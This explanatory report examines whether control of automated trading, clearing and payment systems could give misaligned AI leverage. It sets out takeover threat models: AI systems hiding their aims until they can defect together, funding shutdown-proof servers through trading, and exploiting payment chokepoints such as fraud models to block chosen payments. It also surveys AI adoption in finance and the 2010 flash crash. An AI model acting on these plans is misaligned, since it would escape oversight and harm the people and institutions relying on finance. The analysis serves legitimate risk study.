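# Automated trading, clearing and payments as a source of leverage for misaligned AI

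## What do trading, clearing and payment systems do, and why would they matter to a misaligned AI?

Automated trading, clearing and payment systems match buyers with sellers in financial markets, work out what each side owes, and move securities and money between accounts. Exchanges, clearing houses, banks and central banks run them. They come up in debates about AI safety because some arguments that AI could overpower humanity assume that misaligned AI systems will already be running important parts of the economy, including finance, when they turn against people. Misaligned systems pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. Controlling finance would give them leverage if it gave them power over much else, which depends partly on what the financial systems do and where people are still involved.

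### One share purchase

Suppose an investor in the United States places an order with a broker to buy 100 shares of a listed company. A computer program could also have placed the order. In algorithmic trading, a program decides the timing, price or size of orders, whether or not it uses AI. High-frequency trading is algorithmic trading at very high speed and volume, by firms that usually hold their positions only briefly.

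The broker passes the order to an exchange, where software matches it with an order to sell, usually the one with the lowest price or, if prices are equal, the one that arrived first. In a liquid market, the investor can buy without moving the price much. Nobody at the exchange approves the individual trade, but people can still intervene. The investor or the broker can cancel the order until it is matched, and a firm that trades by program can use a kill switch, which cancels a trading system's open orders and blocks new ones. Exchanges also apply circuit breakers, rules that pause trading when a price or index moves beyond a set limit.

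After a trade is matched, it goes through clearing, which means working out and guaranteeing what each side owes before the trade settles. According to *The Lifecycle of a Trade*, by the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), the market's automated systems send the trade's details to a DTCC subsidiary, the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC). NSCC is a central counterparty, a clearing house that becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. Once NSCC has validated a trade, DTCC explains, it guarantees completion even if one side defaults. Clearing houses protect themselves by requiring traders to post collateral, called margin, against possible losses.

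NSCC's main program at this stage is Continuous Net Settlement, which DTCC's *Equities Clearing* describes as a "netting, allotting, and fail-control engine". For each member firm and each security, it combines the day's purchases and sales into one net amount to receive or deliver. A broker whose customers bought 10,000 shares of a company and sold 9,400 has 600 to receive. The program also nets the money owed. According to DTCC, netting reduced $1.77 trillion of trades to just under $38 billion of payments on an average day in 2020. After netting, nobody can hold back the delivery of the investor's 100 shares separately, because they are now part of her broker's net figure.

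Settlement is the transfer of money and securities that completes a trade. From 28 May 2024, many North American securities had to settle one day after the trade, according to notices collected in Glassdoor's *DTCC Company Updates*. The Depository Trust Company (DTC), another DTCC subsidiary, holds the securities. It moves them from the selling firm's account to NSCC's, and then to the buying firm's, by changing entries in its books. The cash follows at the end of the day, when each firm's bank pays or receives one net sum through the National Settlement Service of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. DTC completes about 1.4 million settlement-related transactions a day, worth roughly $600 billion, according to DTCC's *Equity, Corporate & Muni Debt Transaction Processing*. Its software enforces collateral requirements and caps what each firm may owe, so that settlement can finish even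 if the largest participant fails to pay.

Settlement involves little human approval. NSCC sends delivery instructions to DTC on its members' behalf. For trades that large investment managers send through DTCC's post-trade service, the firm delivering the securities must first authorise the delivery, but DTCC does not specify whether a person or a program does this.

### One large payment

Banks make their largest payments to each other through real-time gross settlement systems, which settle each payment individually and immediately and are usually run by central banks. The American system is the Fedwire Funds Service, operated by the regional Federal Reserve Banks. Each Fedwire transfer must be under $10 billion. The average transfer in 2024 was $5.4 million, but the median was only about $18,000 (Federal Reserve Board, *Federal Reserve Action To Expand Fedwire Funds Service and National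 Settlement Service*, 2025), so a minority of very large transfers accounts for most of the value.

When a company asks its bank to pay $50 million to a supplier with an account at another bank, its bank has to turn the request into a payment order. The Federal Reserve's *Fedwire Funds Service* page describes a web application in which authorised staff create an order by hand or upload a file. It also describes an "unattended" connection for banks with more traffic, over which the bank's computers send orders directly. A bank that rarely uses Fedwire can also telephone Reserve Bank staff, who then type in the order.

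No Reserve Bank employee is involved in the next steps unless the order came by telephone. According to the Federal Reserve Board's *Fedwire Funds Transfer System* (2014), the software checks the order's format, looks up the sending bank's balance, debits that bank, credits the receiving bank and notifies both. The order must also meet security controls, and the Reserve Bank may reject it if the sending bank lacks liquidity, meaning that its balance plus any overdraft the Reserve Bank allows would not cover the payment.

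The payment becomes final when the Reserve Bank credits the receiving bank or sends it the payment order, whichever comes first. Settlement finality is the legal rule that neither the system nor the payer's insolvency can undo a settled transfer. A court may still order the recipient to return money, for example after a fraudulent transfer by an insolvent payer, but this does not undo the original payment.

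So most of the human discretion is exercised inside the sending bank, before it sends the order. As one further barrier, the Reserve Banks can monitor an account in real time and reject certain transfers that would push the bank past its overdraft cap. The Federal Reserve Board's *Policy on Payment System Risk and Expanded Real-Time Monitoring* (2018) raised the possibility of using this more widely against errant or fraudulent payments, and the Federal Reserve's *Payment System Risk* page now has forms for banks to opt in or out of a voluntary monitoring programme. The check compares the size of the payment with the money available, so a wrongful payment that the bank can afford would pass.

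Britain has a similar arrangement. The Bank of England runs both the accounts and the high-value payment system, CHAPS, which settled over £344 billion each working day in 2024. CHAPS handles about 0.5% of UK payments by number and 92% by value, according to the Bank's *A brief introduction to the Real-Time Gross Settlement system and CHAPS*. As the Bank of England (2018) described it, instructions arrive over SWIFT, the international messaging network for banks, and the software not only checks and posts payments but also picks out those that can settle simultaneously, so banks need less cash on hand.

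### Rules, models and agents

Fixed-rule programs carry out almost every step described so far. Programmers wrote out the rules, and the same inputs always give the same result. For example, netting a day's trades only takes addition and subtraction, and Fedwire checks a sender's funds by comparing two numbers.

A machine-learning model learns from past examples to produce a prediction or score, such as the likely movement of a share price over the next minute or the chance that a payment is fraudulent. Even its developers may struggle to explain a given score. An AI agent carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. Given one instruction, an agent with a brokerage account might read company reports, choose shares, place the orders and transfer the proceeds.

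The kind of misalignment that worries the writers discussed below requires a system that can pursue a goal, which a netting program cannot do. The program can break, and someone can tamper with it, but it cannot wait for an opportunity to act. An AI system could still gain power over a netting program without replacing it, by placing the trades and payments it processes, by writing and maintaining its code, or by doing the monitoring that is supposed to catch errors and fraud. "AI controls finance" could mean any of these, and each would let an AI do quite different things.

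### Why writers on AI takeover mention finance

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives one version of the argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. He assumes that AI systems want to disempower humanity and asks whether they could. He thinks roughly human ability would be enough because there could be so many such systems, whereas earlier accounts relied on a superintelligence that outwits everyone.

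Karnofsky bases his arithmetic on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the computing power that human-level AI would need. He assumes about 10^30 computing operations to train the system and about 10^14 operations per second to run one copy. Dividing the first by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or around 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same computing power to run some 300 million copies for a year, equal in number to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent hardware to run more copies.

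Companies would deploy these AI systems throughout the economy because they are profitable. The systems would mostly behave well while their numbers and responsibilities grew, "waiting for an opportunity to team up". Karnofsky compares them to a population on the way to revolt, whose members mostly avoid isolated, doomed attacks on their government until they see a real chance of winning together.

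Karnofsky accepts that people could make things harder for the AIs by switching off servers, but he answers that the AIs would acquire property of their own, perhaps bought or rented by human allies. This "AI headquarters" would have servers safe from shutdown. One way he suggests the AIs could earn the money for it is quantitative trading, or trading on mathematical models. He adds in a note that an AI could wire funds from a bank account or use cryptocurrency. In a second scenario, where people have built few AIs, a single system hacks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruits human allies and starts making money to acquire more computing power. Karnofsky suggests that, from outside, this might look like a group of people renting servers to run trading strategies.

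He does not estimate the profits. He admits it is hard to say how fast such systems could make money in markets, but judges that they could quite possibly gather huge resources quickly. That judgment needs more support than he gives it, since hundreds of millions of equally skilled traders would be competing for the same gains.

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is more about many systems failing together than about numbers. In Christiano's account, developers train AI by searching over many possible ways of behaving and keeping whatever scores well. A system that wanted influence for its own sake would also score well, because good performance would earn it trust and wider use. Testing for good behaviour may therefore select for systems that only appear to behave well. Early failures would be scattered, and one of his examples is an automated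 corporation that may "just take the money and run".

Eventually, he argues, society would depend on automation so heavily that it could not recover from a "correlated automation failure". He expects the failure to start when things are already going badly, such as during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In this scenario, a local shock causes a few automated systems to fail. Those failures push other systems further from the situations they were trained on, so they begin to fail too, and frightened people make it worse. He also describes a quieter version, in which leaders keep their formal authority but find that their institutions no longer follow their orders. The post gives a financial counterpart, in which investors "own" shares in ever more profitable companies while their advisers manipulate them into believing that their money has affected the world.

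Four years later, Christiano's talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023) explicitly included finance. He imagined AI systems so widespread that "they do most trades, they run most investment firms", write most code and do most of the monitoring of other AIs. A single system that misbehaved in such a world would usually fail because the others would oppose it or alert people, so rebelling makes sense for any one system only if the rest will join. Christiano likens this to a coup, in which either everyone obeys or everyone defects, and both situations are stable because each person does what everyone else does. A war or a visible run of early successes could shift everyone from obeying to defecting.

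In this report, the term for this outcome is correlated defection, in which many AI systems turn against their operators at about the same time, by agreement or because they share a flaw. In the 2019 post's cascade, by contrast, some systems may only be malfunctioning outside familiar conditions. Christiano hedged the talk heavily, putting his conclusions at "tens of percent". He thought humanity would probably have been all right if every deep-learning system of early 2023 had turned on people at once, but those systems were much weaker than today's.

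A trade or payment passes through several organisations, each with its own checks, so it matters a great deal whether those checks tend to fail together. Dung and Mai (2025) argue that layering AI safety techniques helps only to the extent that the techniques do not all fail under the same conditions. If three checks each miss one bad transaction in ten, and miss them independently, one in a thousand gets past all three. If the broker, the clearing house and the bank all rely on the same flawed model, as many as one in ten could get through.

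Neither Karnofsky nor Christiano shows that finance is decisive. Karnofsky lists trading profits alongside recruiting human allies, developing weapons and breaking into computer systems, and his argument would still hold without them if the AIs could pay for their headquarters some other way. The institutions that fail in Christiano's 2019 post include police forces and armies, and the post does not single out finance. One reader objected in a comment that the post's wording obscures how such stories end, with AI systems commanding military force that people cannot overcome. On that view, finance could help an AI reach the decisive stage but would not determine the outcome.

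### What control could give, and how to judge it

A misaligned AI that controlled finance might be able to stop markets from working or payments from arriving. This disruption could serve as a threat, as cover for action elsewhere, or as the local shock in Christiano's cascade. Control of finance might also give the AI money, through trading profits or transfers, which is the use Karnofsky has in mind.

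Finally, control of these systems could let an AI stop chosen people, firms or governments from paying or trading while everyone else still can. Payment systems have chokepoints that make this possible. The Bank of England counts only about 35 organisations that connect directly to CHAPS. Several thousand financial institutions reach it through them. Software that decided which payments one of those direct members sent could therefore block payments from many other institutions that rely on that member.

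An AI could not easily make money, deny others access to payments, and cause a general breakdown all at once. Money is useful only while sellers accept it and banks transfer it, so in a general breakdown the AI could not spend its own balance either. Denying access also requires a working system, since exclusion hurts most when others can still pay. The victims would notice at once and have reason to complain, whereas a trading profit can look like any other.

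Four tests apply to each use. The first is reach, meaning how many people and institutions feel the effect and how much of their activity stops. In Britain alone, the central securities depository settles over £1 trillion of securities transactions a day, and the Bank of England (2026) warns that disruption to such systems can affect the whole economy. The second is speed, meaning how quickly the effect arrives compared with how quickly people can understand it and respond. The third is lasting effect, meaning what remains after the event is over. A flash crash, a large price fall that happens and mostly reverses within minutes, is very fast but may have little lasting effect. How long an effect has to last depends on its purpose. A few hours of confusion might be enough to cover an attack elsewhere, but an AI that takes money has to keep it until it can spend it.

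Difficulty of override is how hard it would be for people to stop the system, do its work another way or reverse what it has done. This may depend on whether the problem is an ordinary fault or a misaligned AI. When a program breaks, staff can usually assume that it will stay off once they switch it off, and that the logs and messages they use to diagnose it are genuine. They cannot safely assume either if an AI is trying to keep control.

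## How much of trading and payments is automated, and how much of that is AI?

Computer programs place most of the orders in several large financial markets, but the usual estimates of automated trading do not show how many of those programs use AI. The estimates also differ because some count every order a program sends, some count only high-frequency trading, and others count non-bank firms trading with their own money. The estimates given here date from 2009 to 2024, so current shares may differ.

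### Automated trading, market by market

The US Securities and Exchange Commission reported in its *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) that estimates typically put high-frequency trading at 50% or more of total volume in US shares. It added that the term "high-frequency trading" did not yet have a clear definition.

The measured share of high-frequency trading can depend heavily on how it is defined. In *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets* (2014), the European Securities and Markets Authority applied two definitions to the same data. Firms whose main business was high-frequency trading accounted for 24% of the value traded and 58% of orders. Including trading by any firm that changed or cancelled its orders very quickly, which brought in investment banks, raised those shares to 43% and 76%. Fast traders cancel most of their orders, so their share of orders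 is always larger than their share of completed trades.

Haynes and Roberts, economists at the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, found in *Automated Trading in Futures Markets* (2015) that nearly 80% of the volume in currency futures had an automated trader on at least one side, compared with less than half in agricultural futures. Because this measure counts a trade's full volume even if only the buyer or the seller is automated, a figure of 80% could mean that programs did as little as 40% of all the buying and selling (one program in each of those trades) or as much as 80% (two in each).

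Estimates for foreign exchange look much lower, partly because they can cover only execution algorithms, which carry out a decision to buy or sell that someone has already made. In *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020), the Markets Committee of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, put these algorithms at roughly 10% to 20% of global spot currency trading. The figure therefore leaves out high-frequency firms that quote prices all day on their own account.

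A 2015 joint staff report by US regulators on a sharp swing in Treasury prices in October 2014 found that principal trading firms accounted for more than half the volume in Treasury futures and on the electronic platforms where dealers trade with each other. These firms trade their own money, mostly using computer programs. The figure excludes dealers' trades with their customers, which are a large part of the market.

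India's market regulator, SEBI, reported in 2024 that algorithmic trading produced 97% of foreign investors' profits in Indian equity derivatives in the year to March 2024, and 96% of the profits of firms trading on their own account. Algorithmic trading's share of volume could be a good deal lower.

### The "60 to 73 percent" figure

Both ends of the often-cited estimate that algorithms account for 60% to 73% of US share volume appear to come from TABB Group, a consultancy. Articles about automated trading often credit the figure to the BIS or to FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body.

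The 73% figure comes from a July 2009 article in the trade magazine *Advanced Trading* by Rob Iati, a partner at TABB. He estimated that high-frequency firms made up about 2% of the roughly 20,000 trading firms in the US and accounted for 73% of share volume. He defined this group broadly, including the trading desks of some investment banks and a number of hedge funds. TABB later estimated their share of volume at about 61% for 2009 and around half by 2012.

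The range is therefore a consultancy's estimate of high-frequency trading in 2009, near its peak. It is not a current figure for algorithmic trading, whose share may well be higher because many slower investors also use programs to place their orders. There is also no basis for using it as an estimate of AI's share of trading.

### Why algorithmic does not mean AI

Suppose a pension fund wants to sell a million shares without pushing the price down. Its broker may use a program that spreads the sale evenly over the trading day. The American session lasts 390 minutes, so the program sells about 2,560 shares a minute. These orders all count as algorithmic, though the program only divides the shares by the minutes and sends orders on a schedule.

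A better program might use machine learning to forecast how busy the market will be in the next few minutes, and sell more when it predicts many buyers. Its orders would look much the same from outside, and estimates of algorithmic trading would count them the same way. The model chooses only the timing. The fund has already decided what to sell and how much, and ordinary code usually limits the size and price of each order.

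An AI agent that decided for itself what to buy and sell would be a third case, and the one closest to what Karnofsky and Christiano have in mind. The total for algorithmic trading includes all three, so a market could be 90% algorithmic and contain no AI agents. Agents could also replace most of the simpler programs without changing that share much.

### What British firms report about AI agents

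More recent evidence on AI itself comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its fourth survey of the subject with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 86% of them reported using AI, up from 75% in 2024. The mix of firms and the scope of the questions changed between the two surveys, so part of the rise may come from those changes.

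Most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) sets out how much freedom these firms give their agents:

| What the agents may do | Share of firms | Approximate number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% | 84 |
| Take actions within defined restrictions | 46% | 48 |
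| Operate with conditional autonomy | 22% | 23 |
| Operate with broad autonomy | 2% | 2 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one firm can run several kinds of agent. Legal 500 describes the 80% slightly differently, as the share of firms that had deployed any agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Both descriptions can be right if nearly every firm that uses agents has at least one in a supporting role.

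The percentages count firms, so they don't measure how many decisions the agents take or how much money is involved. A bank with one experimental agent counts the same as a bank with a thousand. The ten respondents with the most AI had 43% of all the reported systems and 62% of those that firms rated highly material, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin in *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The 2% of firms with broadly autonomous agents is only two firms, and it would matter much more if one were a major bank than if both were small lenders.

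The firms were most reluctant to let agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. Lewis Silkin report that fewer than 10% expected agents to do these things, even counting planned uses, though the survey answers are self-reported. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), summarises a *Financial Times* report that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself. This probably means that people still choose the strategies and answer for them, while software, some of it using machine learning, does the rest. So much of the market runs on programs that a person at these firms can hardly be approving each order.

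Firms were much more willing to use agents for internal productivity, customer communications and help with writing code. Operations and IT accounted for around 31% of reported AI deployments, the largest share Lewis Silkin mentions. On this evidence, British financial firms still mostly keep agents from placing trades and payments, but they have begun to let agents help write code, which is another way to gain power over a fixed-rule program. A person normally reviews code before a bank uses it, but a reviewer who must read a lot of machine-written code may miss a flaw that a person or an AI inserted on purpose.

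Third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of the highly material ones. Three companies accounted for 79% of the reported relationships with cloud and computing providers, and three for 54% of those with providers of AI models. Only a minority of firms had tested a plan for leaving their cloud provider. For highly material systems from third parties, 81% of firms relied on the vendor's assurances and contract terms, and 24% said they understood such systems in depth, according to the news site ifeng.com. These figures make the earlier example of three checks sharing one flawed model plausible, but the survey counts relationships and cannot show whether any particular broker, clearing house and bank depend on the same model.

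### Other surveys, and the regulators' view

In a global survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 52% of finance firms were already using agentic AI, though many of the uses were lower-risk, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. *An eye on AI in financial services*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, describes what appears to be the same survey and says that over half of firms were experimenting with agents, but only around 21% had gone beyond the pilot stage. Burges Salmon suspects that most of the 21% are financial technology companies whose products handle narrow, repetitive tasks.

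The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the whole financial system, reached a similar view in November 2026. Business Quarter reports that the committee considers the use of agentic AI in systemically important functions to be limited so far, but wants safeguards to increase as firms give agents more authority. This is the most relevant official judgement for the takeover argument, because it concerns the functions whose failure would hurt everyone else, and most of the agents in the survey do not perform them.

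This judgement also covers only one country at one moment, and the Bank of England does not expect it to last. In its 2026 *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a reply to a committee of MPs, the Bank wrote that risks "are likely to increase, potentially rapidly", as firms plan to use more advanced AI. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to align and control agents, individually and in groups. According to Banking Exchange, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, told a European Central Bank forum that firms probably cannot expect a person to oversee everything an agent does. If she is right, the most common arrangement in the survey, in which an agent recommends and a person decides, may be temporary.

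### Where AI acts in payments

Payment systems are more thoroughly automated than markets, but their core contains less AI. Fedwire and CHAPS check and post payments by fixed rules. Outside this core, banks use AI to judge whether a payment looks fraudulent and possibly to decide which payments to send first. More recently, customers' software has begun using AI to decide whether to pay.

Fraud screening is the oldest of these uses. The bank sets a threshold for the model's score, and software declines any payment that scores above it or holds the payment for staff to examine. Firms in the 2024 edition of the British survey ranked fraud and money-laundering checks among the areas where AI helped most, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. The trade body techUK says in *Agents of Change* (2026) that contact centres already use AI agents to detect fraud,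 though techUK represents the technology industry and has an interest in presenting adoption as advanced.

A fraud model can stop a payment but cannot order one, so an AI that controlled the model could keep chosen people or firms from paying. If a bank handles a million payments a day and holds one in a thousand for review, its staff have 1,000 cases to check. If a faulty or misaligned model held one in twenty, they would have 50,000, and most of those customers would wait. The bank would notice this quickly, but it would have more trouble noticing a model that held up the payments of only a few chosen customers or let a few fraudulent payments through, because fraud screening makes both kinds of mistake on a normal day.

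### An AI agent as a bank's cash manager

A bank's cash managers decide when to release large payments. Paying early uses up the bank's balance and may leave too little for an urgent payment. Waiting for money to come in from other banks saves liquidity, but the other banks may be waiting for the same reason.

In the BIS working paper *AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (2025), Aldasoro and Desai tested whether a general-purpose AI model could do this job. They asked a ChatGPT reasoning model, with no special training for the task, what to do when money was short, an urgent payment might arrive or several payments competed for the same funds. The model kept a reserve for unexpected payments, put urgent ones first and weighed the cost of delay against the cost of using up cash, much as a careful human manager would.

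Aldasoro and Desai concluded that banks could automate routine cash management with such models. Their experiment shows that the models have the ability, but it used simplified simulations in which the model only made recommendations and nobody tried to mislead it. An agent that did this work for a large bank could delay payments to others without breaking any rule, because delaying payments is a normal part of the job.

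### Agents that shop and pay

AI agents have come closest to moving money themselves in consumer payments. In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced schemes in which an agent receives a digital token instead of the customer's card number. The card network can tie the token to that agent and to limits set by the customer. In September 2025, OpenAI began letting American users buy from some online sellers inside ChatGPT, with the user confirming each order.

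In the UK, AI agents began making payments straight from bank accounts a year later. The payment company GoCardless says in *Black Friday*, a press release from November 2026, that it took the country's first such payment that September, a recurring donation to the food-bank charity Trussell, and that one-off payments followed in October. GoCardless developed the checkout in an FCA programme for testing AI under real conditions, and kept a human in the loop.

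AI agents now make payments outside the laboratory, but in Britain this is still at an early stage. Legal 500 reports that applicants to the FCA's testing schemes still include several agentic payment pilots, and the British government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* calls such payments an emerging use. An FCA report of July 2026, described in PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026), treats agents that manage a customer's finances within agreed limits as a future development. Customers are also hesitant. In a YouGov poll for GoCardless, 13% of British adults said they were likely to let AI make a payment for them in the next year, and 37% would want to approve every transaction. GoCardless, which sells the service, expects take-up to be higher once more options exist.

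Businesses may let agents make payments sooner than shoppers do. In a survey of 1,754 senior leaders in business and government by the consultancy EY (2026), 21% said their organisations let agents initiate financial transactions. That is at least twice the share of British financial firms that expect to let agents initiate payments. The two surveys asked different questions of different people, and the transactions in EY's survey could include many small supplier invoices. Still, EY's result suggests that agents may reach the payment system through banks' customers before banks put agents in charge of payments.

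A bank's defences then depend on whether it can tell an agent from a person. Business Quarter reports that some financial institutions have restricted third parties' automated access to customer accounts. It adds that firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. The Financial Policy Committee also found that it is not settled who is liable, and who compensates the customer, when an agent's transaction goes wrong.

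## How fast do automated markets spread a shock, and how long does the damage last?

Automated markets can spread a shock from one market to hundreds of securities within minutes, and prices have usually recovered the same day. Lasting losses tend to fall on whoever sold at the worst moment, or on the firm whose program went wrong. Such shocks don't require AI. In the best-documented case, the US flash crash of 6 May 2010, the program that investigators blamed followed a simple arithmetic rule.

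### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The main official account is a joint report that the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) completed in September 2010. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length and adds a study of every trade in the E-mini, the market where the fall began. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies, and its buyers and sellers gain or lose cash as the index moves. Each contract then represented about $55,000 of shares, so an investor who feared a fall could protect a large portfolio by selling E-minis, which is much quicker than selling shares in hundreds of companies.

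Investors were already worried that Greece would default, and at about 1 p.m. New York time the euro began to fall sharply. By mid-afternoon, according to CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton's *Crash Cart* (2010), "liquidity was drying up and sellers were having difficulty finding buyers".

At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. The joint report did not name the firm, but officials confirmed to the Los Angeles Times (2010) that it was the fund manager Waddell & Reed. Each minute, the program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, with no minimum price and no time limit. If 20,000 contracts traded in one minute, its target for the next was 1,800, and if 100,000 traded, its target was 9,000.

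A rule like this normally keeps a seller from swamping the market, because heavy trading usually means plenty of buyers. But volume also rises when traders hurriedly pass the same contracts to each other, and then the program sells faster even though there are no more real buyers than before. The sale on 6 May took about 20 minutes. According to the joint report, the same firm had earlier taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts in a similar programme, using both manual and automated trading that took account of price and time.

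For the first nine minutes, other traders absorbed the selling. High-frequency firms built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Other buyers were arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets. They bought the cheapened futures and simultaneously sold the shares in the index, or SPY, a fund that tracks it, which spread the selling pressure to the share market. For example, an arbitrageur who buys futures at 1,100 and sells the equivalent shares at 1,102 makes a small profit.

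Between 2:41 and 2:44, the high-frequency firms "aggressively" sold about 2,000 of their contracts, according to the report as quoted by FOW, while the selling program continued. SPY fell about 3% in those minutes. The high-frequency firms then began trading mainly with each other. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, almost half of all the volume, but their net purchases were only about 200 contracts.

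By 2:45:28, orders to buy fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At about $55,000 per contract, that was under $58 million of demand for the most heavily traded US share-index contract. Terrence Duffy (2010), the executive chairman of CME Group, which runs the E-mini market, told the US Senate that the price had just dropped 12.75 points, or more than 1%, in about half a second on the sale of 1,100 contracts.

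The drop set off an automatic five-second pause, during which traders could enter, change or cancel orders but no trades took place. The exchange's software then held an auction to find a new starting price. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

By then, Waddell & Reed's program had sold about 35,000 contracts. This was less than half of the more than 80,000 contracts that all investors building short positions had sold since 2:32. Investors on the other side had bought only about 50,000, so buying fell short of selling by about 30,000 contracts.

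The futures were recovering, but many individual shares were still falling. At firms that usually stood ready to buy, systems automatically stopped trading after large price moves, and staff had to work out whether the prices were real. Sell orders kept arriving, many of them stop-loss orders from ordinary investors, which tell a broker to sell once a share drops to a chosen price. With so few buyers left, some of these orders were filled at placeholder bids of about a cent, which nobody had expected to use.

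Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its level before the drop, and most shares had returned to sensible prices. The Dow Jones index, which had fallen more than 600 points in 15 minutes, closed 347 points down.

That evening the exchanges and FINRA agreed to cancel trades at prices at least 60% off their earlier level. An investor who had sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but a sale at $17 stood because it was only 57.5% off. That seller lost more than half the share's value, although the price was back to about $40 within half an hour.

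### What high-frequency traders did

Early press accounts said computerised traders had panicked and switched off. Kirilenko and colleagues could check this for the futures market, because the CFTC gave them trading records for more than 15,000 accounts from 3 to 6 May. They used only the three days before the crash to identify intermediaries, meaning accounts that bought and sold all day but held little at any time. They classed the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders and the rest, nearly 200, as market makers.

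On those three days, high-frequency traders took part in about a third of all trading by volume, but together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, either then or on 6 May. High-frequency traders and market makers combined held at most 6,000, while the selling program was for 75,000. These firms could therefore pass contracts along very fast, but could hold few of them until longer-term buyers appeared.

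Kirilenko and colleagues measured how each group's holdings changed from second to second as prices changed, and compared the ordinary days with the crash. While prices were falling, this relationship hardly changed for high-frequency traders, but it did change for market makers, which fits the theory that slower intermediaries pull back when risk rises. The data covered only completed trades and left out orders that either group cancelled.

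The high-frequency traders had an advantage over everyone else, even on calm days. From 3 to 5 May, they made 34% of all purchases that accepted a seller's waiting offer. They made 58% of such purchases among the last 100 contracts before the price rose, but only 15% among the first 100 at the new price. They were very good at buying the last contracts at the old price, which left slower traders to pay the higher one.

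Kirilenko and colleagues changed their account of high-frequency traders' role in the crash as their paper developed. In the 2011 draft, they concluded that these traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. In the 2014 draft, they wrote that the traders had contributed to it by "demanding immediacy ahead of other market participants". In the abstract of the published article, they dropped both claims and reported only that the traders' trading pattern did not change. These conclusions can be reconciled, because selling 2,000 contracts to get back to a normal holding is routine on a quiet day but can still deepen a fall when almost nobody is buying. The crash therefore did not require any program to malfunction or change its behaviour, which makes such a crash hard to prevent by testing each program separately.

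### The dispute over causes

Soon after the official findings, Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the industry doubted one fund manager's order could have had such a large effect. The order was large, but its 75,000 E-minis were only about 3% of the average daily volume of about 2.4 million over the previous three days. Chilton also thought there was "no one culprit".

Kirilenko and colleagues list several rival or additional explanations. The data company Nanex argued that the seller's program only posted offers and waited for buyers to accept them, which would make it unlikely to have driven the price down. Menkveld and Yueshen studied the seller's own trades and found that half of its orders were market orders, which sell at once at the best price available. They suggested that the arbitrage link between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down, so buyers in one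 market could no longer support the price in the other. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found abnormal "order-flow toxicity" in the hours before the crash, meaning trading was so one-sided that intermediaries were likely to lose money by taking the other side. That would have given them a reason to withdraw before Waddell & Reed sold anything.

According to a *New York Times* summary of the joint report, highlighted by Mother Jones (2010), manipulation had not caused the plunge. In April 2015, however, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to give other traders a false idea of supply or demand. The CFTC alleged that for more than two hours on 6 May, Sarao kept $170 million to $200 million of such sell orders in the E-mini market, at times between 20% and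 29% of all sell orders there.

Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. In 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in jail and a year of home confinement. His plea established that he manipulated the market, but not that he caused the crash. The CFTC claimed only that his orders had contributed to the imbalance. He had also switched off the program placing them at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin later reconstructed the day from order-book data. They judged it highly unlikely that his orders had caused the crash and found the official explanation consistent with the data.

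On this evidence, a nervous market with few buyers and a large seller that ignored the price were probably enough to cause the crash, and Sarao may have made the market slightly weaker. The trading took minutes, but the official explanation took almost five months and charging Sarao with manipulation took nearly five years, even though the exchange had a record of every trade.

### How selling leads to more selling

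In 2010, as in most flash crashes, falling prices led traders to cancel orders, which made prices fall further. Suppose traders have placed orders to buy 1,000 contracts at the current price and another 1,000 at each price step below it. A sale of 2,000 contracts uses up the orders at two steps. The drop makes other traders nervous, and they cancel nine-tenths of their orders, leaving 100 contracts at each step. The same sale of 2,000 would now use up the orders at twenty steps.

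Selling reduces liquidity, so the next sale moves the price further. That larger move causes more selling because it triggers stop-loss orders, breaches trading firms' risk limits, and leaves people who trade with borrowed money short of margin, so their brokers sell their holdings.

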